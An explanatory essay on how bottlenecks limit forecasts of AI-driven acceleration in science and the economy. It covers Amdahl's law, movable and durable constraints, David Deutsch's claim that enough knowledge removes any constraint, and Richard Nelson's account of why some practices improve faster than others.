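# Telling movable bottlenecks from durable ones in arguments about AI acceleration

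## What a bottleneck is, and why forecasts of AI progress turn on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does part of the intellectual work of science, and forecasters disagree widely about what would follow if it did most of it. If AI did the thinking in some field a hundred times faster than people do now, how much faster would the field advance? Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that biology would speed up enormously. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) gives his forecast as 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, or roughly a tenfold speed-up. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, argues that the pace of research is set by legal agreements between universities, approvals for access to genomic data, hiring, visas and peer review, and that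 AI currently improves almost none of these.

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) analyzed a hypothetical three-year biomedical project. They assumed 24 months of cognitive work (reading, designing experiments, analyzing data, writing) and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months go to biological processes that can't be sped up, such as the growth of cells or tumors. Doing the cognitive work 100 times faster cuts it from 24 months to about a week, but the project still takes a little over 12 months, so the overall speedup is only about threefold. To reach a tenfold speedup, they had to assume that robots also do the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster.

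The hundredfold figure is generous. It comes from demonstrations on single tasks, such as a system that wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes, where human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted eight senior biomedical researchers. Seven thought the assumed speed-up was too high for generating hypotheses, and seven thought it was too high for running experiments. But the model also omits a possible source of further speed-up, because it does not allow computer simulation to replace any of the slow experiments. Much of the dispute about AI and progress is about which of these corrections is bigger.

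### Bottlenecks, binding constraints and complements

A *bottleneck* is the input or step whose shortage currently limits the output, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little. Amodei uses the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. With 100 single-seat planes and 40 pilots, it can put 40 planes in the air. Pilots are the bottleneck, because each new pilot would put another plane in the air, while 50 more planes would add nothing.

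A constraint is *binding* if it limits output now. Suppose the airfields can handle only 70 planes at a time. That limit does not bind while there are only 40 pilots, and someone studying the air force's records from that period would see no sign of it. It starts to bind once there are 70 pilots.

Planes and pilots are *complements*, inputs for which having more of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Two makes of plane, by contrast, can largely replace each other. Many pairs of inputs fall somewhere between, and economists describe how far one input can replace another with a single number, the elasticity of substitution. Amodei proposes treating intelligence as another input and asking what more of it adds when the other inputs stay the same. It may add little in particle physics, which already has plenty of theories, because cleverer theorists would still have too little accelerator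 data to choose between them.

### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic behind the three-year project is older than modern AI. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl made an argument about machines with many processors, now known as Amdahl's law. Let *f* be the share of the total time that goes to work of the kind that speeds up, and let *S* be the factor by which it speeds up. The rest of the work, 1 − *f*, takes as long as before. The whole job then takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*S* of its old time, and

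speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*S*).

As *S* grows without limit, *f*/*S* approaches zero and the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − *f*), the maximum gain from making the accelerated part instantaneous.

| Share of the time that speeds up (*f*) | Speed-up if that part is 100 times faster | Speed-up if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 |

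In the biomedical project, thinking takes 24 of 36 months, so *f* is two thirds and the ceiling is 3. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people who delegate work to AI agents. The agents take the place of the processors, and the slow share is the part of a task new enough to need human thought.

The ceiling is very sensitive to *f* when *f* is close to 1. Two forecasters who put AI's share of the work at 90 and 99 percent nearly agree about the field, but their ceilings differ by a factor of ten. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests that AI could address perhaps 90 percent of what slows pure mathematics, for a tenfold speed-up, and perhaps 30 percent of what slows commercial aviation, for a speed-up of about 1.4. These shares are illustrative guesses. Mathematics would still have a much higher ceiling than aviation if they were off by a fair amount,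 but raising the share for mathematics from 90 to 95 percent would double its ceiling to twenty.

The formula assumes a fixed split between the part that speeds up and the part that does not, according to *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026), a paper on computer design. In research that split can change, because better thinking can reduce the amount of slow work. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion of AI research, argues that the slowest step can hold back a complex process, but also that excellent choices of experiments can partly compensate for slow ones. If better choices halved the laboratory work in the three-year project from 12 months to 6, the ceiling on the speedup would rise from 3 to 6, even with every instrument running at its old speed.

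So Amdahl's law limits how fast a field can carry out its *present* procedure. Skeptics often treat this as a limit on the field itself, which is correct only if the procedure doesn't change. Optimists who expect a new procedure should explain which slow steps it would shorten and by how much.

### The same arithmetic for a whole economy

*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, describes an imaginary economy that only writes opinion pieces and constructs buildings. If AI makes the writing a hundred times faster, the economy may only double in size, because people still want buildings and an opinion piece is a poor substitute for one. This roughly matches the first row of the table. The essay applies the same point to research, using the example of a scientist who summarizes papers and pipettes fluids. If AI automates the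 summaries, someone still has to do the pipetting before there can be a next paper.

Forecasts for the real economy vary far more than the toy example might suggest. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares projections from two economists. Daron Acemoglu projects a productivity gain of 0.71 percent over ten years, while Anton Korinek has scenarios in which output grows by up to 18 percent *a year*. Disagreement about how good AI will get may not fully explain the gap.

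Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested that supposition in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress was by 2030, and what growth they expected overall and under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Disagreement about what AI of a given ability would do to the economy accounted for 16.1 percent of the total variance in the growth forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about how able AI would become accounted for 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, the economists explained their forecasts by citing sectors where human labor is the bottleneck, the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and the time it takes to build power plants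 and data centers.

The result is good evidence that economists' forecasts depend on bottlenecks, but the 0.3 percent needs careful interpretation. The median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.0 percent under slow AI progress and 3.3 percent under rapid progress. If even very capable AI adds little more than a percentage point, disagreement about which scenario is coming cannot move two economists' forecasts far apart. The 0.3 percent therefore partly reflects a belief, common among these economists, that other constraints will still limit growth. Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that the disagreement was "about the AI, not about the economics", and that may well be right among people who expect AI to transform growth.

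Karger and colleagues also point out that each scenario combined progress in thinking with progress in robotics. Respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues take this pattern as reassurance that respondents understood the scenarios the same way. It also means that some of the disagreement they attribute to economics could be about whether physical work stays slow.

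### Four ways a bottleneck can go

People who argue about whether AI will "remove" a bottleneck often mean different things by "remove". The word can refer to at least four different events, which affect output differently.

**Someone relaxes the bottleneck.** The air force trains more pilots, though it needs them as much as before. In particle physics, someone builds a bigger accelerator, and Amodei suggests that AI might speed up the construction. Output rises until some other input runs short.

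**Someone bypasses the bottleneck.** If the air force buys drones, the number of pilots in cockpits no longer limits the missions that drones can fly. In Amodei's example from biology, a new experimental method lets researchers learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals, so they no longer have to wait for the animals to grow. Bypasses are hard to foresee for people used to a field's usual procedure, and a calculation with a fixed *f* leaves them out.

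**The goal changes.** Hebenstreit and colleagues report that a paper takes on average 199 days to get from preprint, the version researchers post online themselves, to publication in a journal. That delay holds up a group that wants a journal article. If the group decides it only wants colleagues to be able to use the result, the delay no longer matters, though the journal is as slow as before. Gustafson made a similar point in reply to Amdahl in 1988, arguing that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems in the same time, so the time for one fixed problem is the wrong measure. *The Novelty Bottleneck* applies this point to AI agents, which may get through many more routine problems in a week without finishing a novel one any sooner. Changing the goal can be sensible, but it can also let someone who predicted faster cures defend a failed forecast by pointing to the many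 papers that were produced faster.

**When a bottleneck is removed, the next constraint binds immediately.** If the air force trains 60 more pilots, its airfields still limit it to 70 planes. In the biomedical project, biology takes a fixed three months, about 8 percent of the original time. Once thinking is a hundred times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, and those same three months are 83 percent of it.

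A constraint that has not limited progress in the past can therefore become the main limit in the future. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes this argument about research in general. Progress depends on the amount of research effort and on the means of dividing up that effort and combining the results, and whichever is scarcer sets the limit. Trammell thinks that research effort has usually been the scarcer of the two. AI could make effort abundant, and then the other limit would start to matter. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they must find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A later team with better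 tools might rebuild the factory far more quickly, so the limit on speed depends on the tools available at the time.

### Movable and durable bottlenecks

A bottleneck is *movable* if it is likely to stop limiting progress within a stated period, given a stated increase in research effort. It is *durable* if it is likely to keep limiting progress throughout that period despite that increase. A durable bottleneck need not be permanent or result from a law of nature.

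The terms "movable" and "durable" are incomplete without a period and an increase in resources. If it takes two years to train a pilot, a shortage of pilots is durable over the next six months, however much the air force spends. Over five years, the shortage is movable if the number of instructors doubles, but it may be durable if no instructors are added. "It will go eventually" and "it will hold for ten years" can both be true of the same bottleneck, so people who make these two claims may not disagree. Removing a bottleneck may also do little for output, because another may take its place almost immediately.

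Amodei does distinguish the short run from the long run, arguing that constraints that are hard at first may weaken later as intelligence provides ways around them. He thinks what matters is how fast this happens and in what order. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, a short post on an economics blog, replies that human imperfections and institutional and legal constraints are "more binding" than Amodei thinks, so progress will be slower. The post gives no dates, and "more binding" could mean that the constraints will last longer or that they will slow progress more while they last, so we can't tell how far apart the two views are.

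A better-documented dispute narrowed once the two sides attached dates to their claims. In the same month of 2025, one group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon transforms the world, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Members of both camps met at a workshop that July and spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, records what they agreed on. Both sides thought the world would probably still look much as it does today in early 2029. They also thought that, until AI can do virtually everything top human experts can, automating one part of AI research would leave some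 other part as the bottleneck.

Specifying the increase in capability narrowed the disagreement further. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that if AI of that strength did arrive and spread within a decade, its effects would be far from normal, but they doubt that this will happen. The three *AI 2027* forecasters gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for its arrival, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The two groups still disagree, but almost entirely about the years after 2029.

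Putting dates on the shared view also exposed a mistake in it. Both camps expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but AI's mathematical results in 2026 have already exceeded that forecast.

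## The argument that enough knowledge removes any constraint

In mathematics, AI has already done what both camps thought it could not do by early 2029, so perhaps other limits also reflect only a lack of knowledge, and enough new knowledge will remove them. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computation, makes the most general case for this view. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a newsletter essay on Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quotes the book's central claim that any physical transformation not forbidden by the laws of nature "is achievable, given the right knowledge".

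### Deutsch's claim and his reason for it

According to this argument, people could do anything that no law of nature forbids if they had the right knowledge. An obstacle that would always stop them, whatever they learned, would be a regularity in nature, as dependable as the failure of perpetual-motion machines, and such a regularity is itself a law of nature. Harris (2016) put the argument to Deutsch in roughly these terms in *Surviving the Cosmos*, a podcast interview. Deutsch accepted the summary and called the result a "momentous dichotomy": either the laws of nature rule a thing out or knowledge can achieve it. He gave the example of leaving the solar system. If people could never do it, the laws of physics would have to contain some distance that no traveler could cross, say a thousand times that from the Earth to the Sun, and the laws we know contain no such limit.

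Deutsch gives a more technical version in *Constructor Theory* (2012), where he proposes rebuilding physics around statements about which transformations are possible. He calls a task possible if no law of nature limits how accurately something could perform it, short of perfection. A possible task may still never be performed, either by accident or because people lack the knowledge or wealth, which Deutsch calls "parochial" obstacles. A task is impossible in his sense only if some obstacle would remain however much knowledge increased.

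He applies the claim even to a cube of nearly empty intergalactic space as wide as the solar system. A machine with the right program could gather the stray hydrogen there, turn it into heavier elements and build a space station, whose inhabitants could then build a colony. He argues that known physics allows this, so only knowledge is missing, but he doesn't say when any of it might happen.

### Amodei's more moderate version

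Amodei's 2024 essay makes a weaker claim and gives rough dates for it. Amodei expects factors such as slow experiments and hardware, scarce data and social obstacles to limit intelligence heavily at first, but he thinks intelligence later "increasingly routes around" them. They may never disappear completely, and physical laws always hold. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

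Most of his examples are bypasses. AI might help to create jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy, or improve the underlying science until researchers need fewer trials in people. Similarly, he expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what the improvement achieves. A commenter on *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a later interview in which he doubted that, in some areas, a "Machine God" would be much more effective than a very large number of geniuses.

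### The argument in numbered premises

Anyone who combines Deutsch's generality with Amodei's dates gets an argument that neither of them makes. It is the *dissolvability argument*:

1. No law of nature imposes the constraint.
2. People can achieve anything that no law of nature forbids, given the right knowledge.
3. AI will supply knowledge in abundance.
4. So the constraint will soon stop limiting progress.

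People rarely state this argument in full, but parts of it are common. In an online discussion of Amodei's essay, one commenter finds it implausible that nanotechnology would not arrive "relatively quickly, if it's physically realizable". In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee says many of their own beliefs about good futures have a similar form: something is probably physically possible, a powerful civilization could probably put it to good use, and therefore it will probably happen.

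### What the laws of nature rule out

Even the first premise is hard to check, because a law may rule out less than it seems to. One of the physical limits Amodei lists is the minimum energy a computer must use for each bit of information it erases. A commenter on Amodei's essay replies that the law applies only to erasing. A computer could in principle avoid most of this energy use by running its own steps backwards to clear its intermediate results. Another commenter objects, with more than 95 percent confidence, that the computer will eventually have to erase its memory anyway, but later admits to overconfidence after a third explains that the computer must spend the energy only on results it keeps or passes on. Someone else estimates that an Nvidia chip then in wide use for AI uses about ten million times the minimum energy, so the law is far from binding on either reading.

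The laws of nature can rule out more tasks when there is a deadline. Harris asked Deutsch to imagine two competent surgeons on an island where everything has the consistency of soft cheese. A friend has appendicitis, and the surgeons know how to operate but can't. Deutsch agreed that perhaps no knowledge on the island would be enough to save the patient. He compared the case to reaching the nearest star within a year, which the speed of light rules out from where we are. He said his claim was about whether people can turn some matter into other matter at all, not about tasks with time limits, such as "getting to a distant planet in a certain time."

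Forecasts about AI concern tasks of the kind that Deutsch sets aside. They cover a set period and start from the laboratories, factories and governments that exist when it begins. No law of nature forbids curing most diseases, but those laws together with the present state of the world may well rule out curing a particular one by 2035. The first two premises are plausible when no deadline is set, but then they can't be used to predict when something will happen. A forecast with a deadline requires showing that the necessary steps fit into the time available, which is usually what the two sides disagree about.

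### From possible to actual

Deutsch separates what people can do from what they will do. He told Harris that "nothing is guaranteed", including the survival of civilization. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he told Horgan that by optimism he means the proposition that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, and that reason and science can supply that knowledge. He also said he expects progress to continue, but he presented this as a second kind of optimism, and it does not follow from the first.

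Deutsch thinks that humans have had the capacity for science for almost their entire existence, but that their cultures kept them from practicing it. If he is right, no law of nature prevented early humans from developing antibiotics, yet it still took humans far longer than all of recorded history to develop them.

Preparation accounts for part of the gap. In *Constructor Theory*, performing a task does not include building the machine that performs it or collecting the materials. Deutsch calls the task plus this preparation "pharaonic", after the pharaoh who made the Israelites find their own materials for bricks. The task of making one Higgs particle out of hydrogen is easy to state, but he suspects the simplest machine for it may be a particle accelerator kilometers across. A forecast has to cover the pharaonic task, because nobody can make the particle until somebody has built the accelerator.

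### Knowledge that thinking alone cannot supply

Deutsch claims that *some* knowledge would remove a given constraint. It does not follow that anyone could get that knowledge by thinking, which is what AI makes easier. The economics writer Noah Smith discusses this difference in a 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion. He quotes Clifford Sosin's view that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster but "doesn't produce new facts". He also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. On this view, a better mind gets more out of the same information until there is little left to extract.

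Some knowledge exists only in practice. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimeter tall. Smith says even Zeiss couldn't write down how it makes them this smooth, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread among many employees. Smith thinks AI could pick up such skills from cameras and sensors in a factory and then suggest improvements, many of which would fail when tried. That could make learning much faster, but each suggestion would still need a trial on real equipment.

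Other facts take time to come into existence. Amodei thinks AI might help double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, and he notes that we may not know by then whether it has happened.

The opposite also happens, and facts can be available for years before anyone sees their use. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that biologists adapted from a bacterial immune system. He says they had known of the bacterial system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. He suggests several signs that a field is short of thinking rather than experiments. The same few researchers make many of the major discoveries, which points to skill. Small projects that looked unpromising often succeed. And if most discoveries do not depend on one another, people can pursue many of them at once.

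These are good things to check in any field, but CRISPR is a weaker example than Amodei suggests. Biologists in the 1980s saw odd repeating DNA sequences. They didn't establish that the sequences belong to an immune system until the 2000s, partly through experiments on live bacteria. Better thinking might well have shortened the 25 years, but biologists spent some of that time establishing the facts.

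### Permission and payment

Deutsch told Harris that creating knowledge takes effort but applying it is automatic. Once someone had invented clothes, the clothes kept people warm without further effort. Application has been less automatic for nuclear power and supersonic flight, which Amodei cites as technologies that work but that regulation or misplaced fears have held back. The economist Tyler Cowen's objection at Marginal Revolution, that institutions and laws are tighter constraints than Amodei thinks, applies to Deutsch's claim about application. Ruxandra Teslo, another writer Smith quotes, likewise blames governance and other frictions for how little the world has changed since AI became so capable.

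Deutsch could answer by defining "knowledge" broadly, as *Constructor Theory* already does. Its account of how a transformation comes about includes why people keep the proposal to carry it out and reject rival proposals, and it counts moral knowledge among the causes. On this reading, a company that cannot get approval for a reactor lacks the knowledge of how to persuade the regulator. This preserves the second premise but makes the third harder to defend, because AI must supply abundant knowledge of how to change minds and laws as well as how to build reactors.

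Some people expect that enough knowledge would remove any constraint. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel raises for discussion the argument that, once AI research is automated, four or five more years of progress at the current pace would make AI better than people at basically any job. Under this argument, AI would outmaneuver Lyndon Johnson in the Texas politics of the 1940s and improve the manufacturing process at the chipmaker TSMC. But in politics, unlike in engineering, opponents can use AI too. If the residents who oppose a reactor have the same AI as the company that wants to build it, the dispute may take as long as before. Amodei adds that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people to achieve a goal, so some constraints would hold because the AI respects them.

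Money raises a similar problem. Deutsch defines wealth as the set of transformations someone could carry out without creating new knowledge. He expects it to consist almost entirely of knowledge once there are universal constructors, machines that could build anything physically possible if they had the right program. Nobody has built one, so a company with an excellent reactor design still needs steel, skilled workers and investors who will wait years for their money.

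### From eventually to soon

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that even once we know a machine can compute something, how efficiently it can do so is more than a practical matter. The same applies to how efficiently any constraint can be removed. Suppose a lock has 100 on-off switches, opens for only one setting, and gives no clue about how close a guess is. Trying every setting is certain to open it, but at a billion billion tries per second this takes up to about 40,000 years. A machine a thousand times faster would need only 40 years, but ten more switches would bring the time back to about 40,000. Deutsch's dichotomy treats all these cases alike, because opening the lock is always possible.

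Someone with a drill might open the lock in a few minutes. Optimists about AI usually have a bypass like this in mind, and sometimes they will be right. The forecast then depends on whether a bypass exists, and how fast a machine can try settings is not evidence either way.

The Anthropic employee who reasons from what is physically possible to what will probably happen thinks AI that shares human aims would probably bring nanotechnology, self-copying space probes and vast structures that collect the energy of stars eventually. But the employee puts the odds of this happening within the 5 to 10 years that Amodei's essay covers at only 30 to 40 percent, assuming that powerful AI arrives in roughly its current form. Someone can therefore accept nearly all of the dissolvability argument and still reject the claim that these changes will come soon.

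### Is the second premise true by definition?

Harris worried that Deutsch's claim might be a "clever tautology", like the proof that God must exist because a perfect being that did not exist would be less than perfect. Fallible Pieces raises the same worry, that the claim may mean only that if we know how to solve a problem, we know how to solve it. It answers that Deutsch is making a claim about barriers, namely that there are none except the laws of nature. Deutsch himself answers that his argument explains something. If an obstacle could be permanent without a law of nature making it so, part of nature would have no explanation, and he regards that as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

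This is a reasonable defense of a claim about nature, but it does not help a forecaster. The premise is consistent with a constraint being gone by 2035, because people must then have found the right knowledge, and with it remaining, because they have not found it yet. It therefore gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch asks how an experiment could ever count against a general principle such as the conservation of energy. In the 1920s, physicists found that some atomic nuclei seemed to lose energy when they decayed. Wolfgang Pauli guessed that an undetected particle was carrying the energy off. Deutsch says that if this guess had only saved the principle, physicists would have abandoned both the guess and the principle. They kept both because the particle soon helped to explain other observations.

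The same standard applies to forecasts about AI. A forecaster who explains a miss by saying that the right knowledge was still lacking should say which knowledge, and what else we would expect to see if that is the explanation. Better still, the forecaster should commit in advance to a claim that could turn out false, such as "If the air force doubles its spending on training methods, it will train pilots in half the time within five years." "Knowledge will solve the shortage of pilots" doesn't meet this standard, because it is compatible with any outcome.

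### Routes that nobody can list yet

The best defense of the dissolvability argument comes from a commenter discussing Amodei's essay, who asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks Amodei describes. AI would apply many times more intellectual labor to them than civilization has so far spent on any topic. People can list only the routes that someone has already thought of, and in 1980 nobody could have listed CRISPR as a way to edit genes. Anyone who says a constraint will hold for ten years therefore needs a reason to think the unlisted routes will fail too. Being unable to think of a route is a poor reason if the AI looking for one will be much better at finding them.

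Suppose there are 50 possible routes around a constraint, and each has a 2 percent chance of working within ten years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 percent. If every route also needs approval from the same regulator, and there is a 30 percent chance that the regulator will allow anything of the kind in time, the overall chance falls to about 19 percent. Adding more routes cannot raise it above 30 percent.

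So a skeptic only has to show that every route passes through the same slow step, not examine each route in turn. For example, any direct test of what a treatment does after twenty years has to last twenty years. An optimist can reply that something else may substitute for that step, such as a blood test that predicts the later outcome. The two can then argue about how good the substitute would have to be.

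The defense also doesn't fully support the dissolvability argument's conclusion. If nobody knows which routes around the constraint exist, nobody should be confident that it will hold or that it will disappear by a particular date.

### The persistence argument

The opposite inference, the *persistence argument*, also has premises that people tend to leave out:

1. The constraint has limited output for a long time.
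2. People had good reason to remove it during that time, and they tried.
3. The conditions under which it held will continue.
4. So the constraint will go on limiting output.

*Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, John Horgan's 2011 reply to Deutsch's book in Scientific American, argues that science is running into cognitive, physical and economic limits. He writes that evolution shaped human brains for reproducing, not for understanding "black holes or protein-folding", and that even most physicists cannot make sense of quantum mechanics. Human brains have not changed since then, but in 2024 the creators of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won a Nobel Prize for it. Horgan may still be right that nobody has an intuitive grasp of how proteins fold, but biologists can now predict a protein's shape without one.

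The persistence argument can be sound, and it is strongest when we know why a constraint has held and can see that the reason will still apply. Cells grow at their own pace however clever the biologist is, so an experiment that has to wait for them will probably still have to wait next year. A long record is also stronger evidence if the supposedly scarce input grew a lot during that time and the constraint still held. If the air force had tripled its number of pilots and still flew no more planes, it would have good evidence that pilots were not its bottleneck.

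The argument fails when the constraint held only because some input was scarce and that input then becomes plentiful. The third premise is then false, however long the record is. Smith gives language as an example. Researchers spent decades looking for the principles behind human communication, with little success, and someone could have concluded that machines would not converse fluently for decades more. Language models then learned to do it from enormous amounts of text and computation, even though researchers still have no simple laws of language.

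Many forecasts about AI assume that research effort will become abundant. To cite the past against such a forecast, a skeptic has to argue that something other than scarce effort made the constraint hold. Skeptics can also make their argument as hard to refute as the optimists'. If they answer every removed bottleneck by saying that another will take its place, they can't be proved wrong unless they say which one and how much it will slow progress.

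Smith remarks that few people expected AI to threaten mathematicians' jobs before truck drivers'. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, while long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago. The dissolvability argument applies equally to both jobs, since no law of nature reserves either for humans. The persistence argument also applies equally, since people had always done both. A forecaster would have needed to look at the work itself to tell them apart. A computer can check a proposed counterexample in moments, but a driverless truck has to be shown to work on real roads among other drivers, which requires permission.

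## What constraints are made of, and which kinds knowledge can move

A mathematician without a counterexample needs an idea. A company with a driverless truck needs, among other things, permission to put it on the road. More knowledge acts on these two obstacles in different ways and at different speeds, so a forecaster has to know what a constraint consists of. Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, and he calls the list a guess:

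- *Speed of the outside world.* Cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- *Need for data.* Where nobody has the measurements, more intelligence may not help.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Some systems are so chaotic or tangled that even very powerful AI could hardly predict them better than people can now.
- *Constraints from humans.* Laws, habits and governments stand in the way of many changes.
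- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, and a square centimeter of chip has room for only so many reliable transistors.

The list suits Amodei's question about the value of extra intelligence, but forecasting a particular constraint requires finer distinctions. Amodei puts both cell growth and hardware behavior under the speed of the outside world, but a richer laboratory can buy more microscopes, not faster cells. His human constraints are mostly rules and habits, and he does not mention companies that could develop a drug but would lose money on it. Missing ideas are not on the list because intelligence supplies them. Making these distinctions gives seven kinds of constraint.

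| Kind of constraint | Example | What more knowledge can do | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing idea | A proof nobody has found | Supply the idea | Thinking and checking |
| Missing data that only slow observation can supply | The effects of a treatment after twenty years | Pick better observations and get more out of each | The events themselves |
| Process with a fixed duration | The growth of a tumor in a mouse | Cut the number of rounds, or find a quicker test | The length of a round |
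| Stock of equipment | Particle accelerators | Improve the design and the building methods | Construction and budgets |
| Permission or consent | Approval of a reactor | Supply evidence, or a design that needs no approval | Regulators, courts and voters |
| Incentive | Drugs for diseases of poor countries | Lower the cost, or suggest a way to pay | Whoever might pay |
| Physical or mathematical limit | The speed of light | Nothing, except show that a task does not run into it | Nothing |

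### How fast each kind can move

A bottleneck caused by a missing idea can disappear overnight if people can check the new idea quickly and use it without new equipment. Amodei thinks a shortage of ideas holds back much of biology. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. He guesses that with many more talented researchers, the rate could be at least ten times higher.

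Fixed durations are a more serious obstacle to acceleration, though less serious than they first seem. When experiments must follow one another, the total wait is the number of rounds multiplied by the *cycle time*, which is the time it takes to try something and learn the result. Ten rounds of a two-month animal experiment take 20 months. A laboratory that runs a thousand of these experiments side by side still waits two months for its first results, but if it learns enough from them to finish in three rounds, the total falls to six months, even though each round takes as long as before.

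This explains why Amodei, in his essay, is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one, even though the average rate is at least as high in the first case. A single year leaves too little time for the rounds that have to follow one another.

Data can be slow to arrive because the events are slow, or because nobody has yet done the thing that would produce the data. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), an essay on the limits of automated AI research, concentrates on the second kind. Reed argues that no simulation can reveal how a market will respond to something new, because the simulation's builders do not know the preferences of the people in that market. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. Reed describes spending weeks planning for a board game that takes about twelve hours,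 and finding the plans useless almost as soon as the other players move.

The argument is persuasive about what nobody can learn in isolation, but it doesn't show how long the learning takes. A company that releases a product to a million customers may learn what it needs to know within a week. But the effect of a new school curriculum on what pupils earn at 30 takes decades to appear, however many pupils take part.

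Equipment changes only as fast as people build and replace it. Suppose factory machines last 30 years, their ages are evenly spread, and owners replace them only when they wear out. A better design then takes 15 years to reach half of the factories, however quickly an AI produces it. Owners will scrap old machines early if the new ones justify the expense, so large improvements tend to spread faster than small ones.

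Constraints that come from needing permission have no inherent rate of change. Planning rules that let neighbors block a building may last for fifty years and then be repealed by one vote, and a better building design may have nothing to do with the repeal.

Incentives can also change quickly, but often someone other than the researchers has to change them. Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, points to certain tropical diseases against which medicine has made little progress. Drug companies expect little profit in poor countries, and governments have paid for little of the research. A drug for such a disease might cost $500 million to develop and bring in $200 million. If a fifth of the cost is intellectual work and AI does it for free, the company still loses $200 million. A foundation that promises to buy another $400 million worth of the drug would make the project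 profitable without any new science.

### Why the moon was easier than the schools

Richard Nelson, an economist at Columbia University, spent much of his career asking why a country could put people on the moon and yet fail to give many of its citizens safety, health and a good education. He set out the question in a 1977 book, *The Moon and the Ghetto*.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?*, a 2021 review of a later book, sums up his answer. The people behind the moon landing largely agreed on what they wanted, had a decent idea of how to do it, and could easily tell what worked. They started from powerful existing technologies. The public had to pay but did not otherwise have to change how it lived. The engineers could also divide the project into parts and test each separately. With urban poverty, people disagree about what the problem is and what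 would count as solving it.

Money explains some of the unevenness, as with tropical diseases, but Nelson thinks it can't explain all of it. Many needs go unmet even though anyone who met them would get rich. By 2002 doctors could cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but had no comparable cures for breast and prostate cancer, though neither is a neglected disease of the poor.

His explanation is that people can improve a practice steadily if they can vary it on purpose, find out quickly and reliably whether the variation helped, and repeat the success elsewhere. Aircraft designers could test a wing in a wind tunnel before anyone flew it, and chemical engineers can test a process in a small pilot plant. Where such tests are possible, a strong applied science tends to develop around the practice, and people can then use it to choose which variations to try.

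Schools give poor feedback on which teaching methods work. A method that works in a university's laboratory school often fails in an ordinary one, partly because nobody can write down everything the original teachers did. Pupils also affect one another, their home lives affect how they learn, and lasting effects take years to show. Business know-how varies in the same way. *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how*, a set of lecture slides, lists managing inventories among the skills that improve quickly and choosing mergers among those that improve slowly. A shop restocks every week, while a company may merge once in a decade and never finds out what would have happened without the merger.

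If Nelson is right, bottlenecks labeled "missing idea" can have very different prospects. An AI can propose a thousand proofs and a thousand ways to teach fractions, but only the proofs can be checked quickly. More ideas help much less when testing each one is slow and the results are ambiguous.

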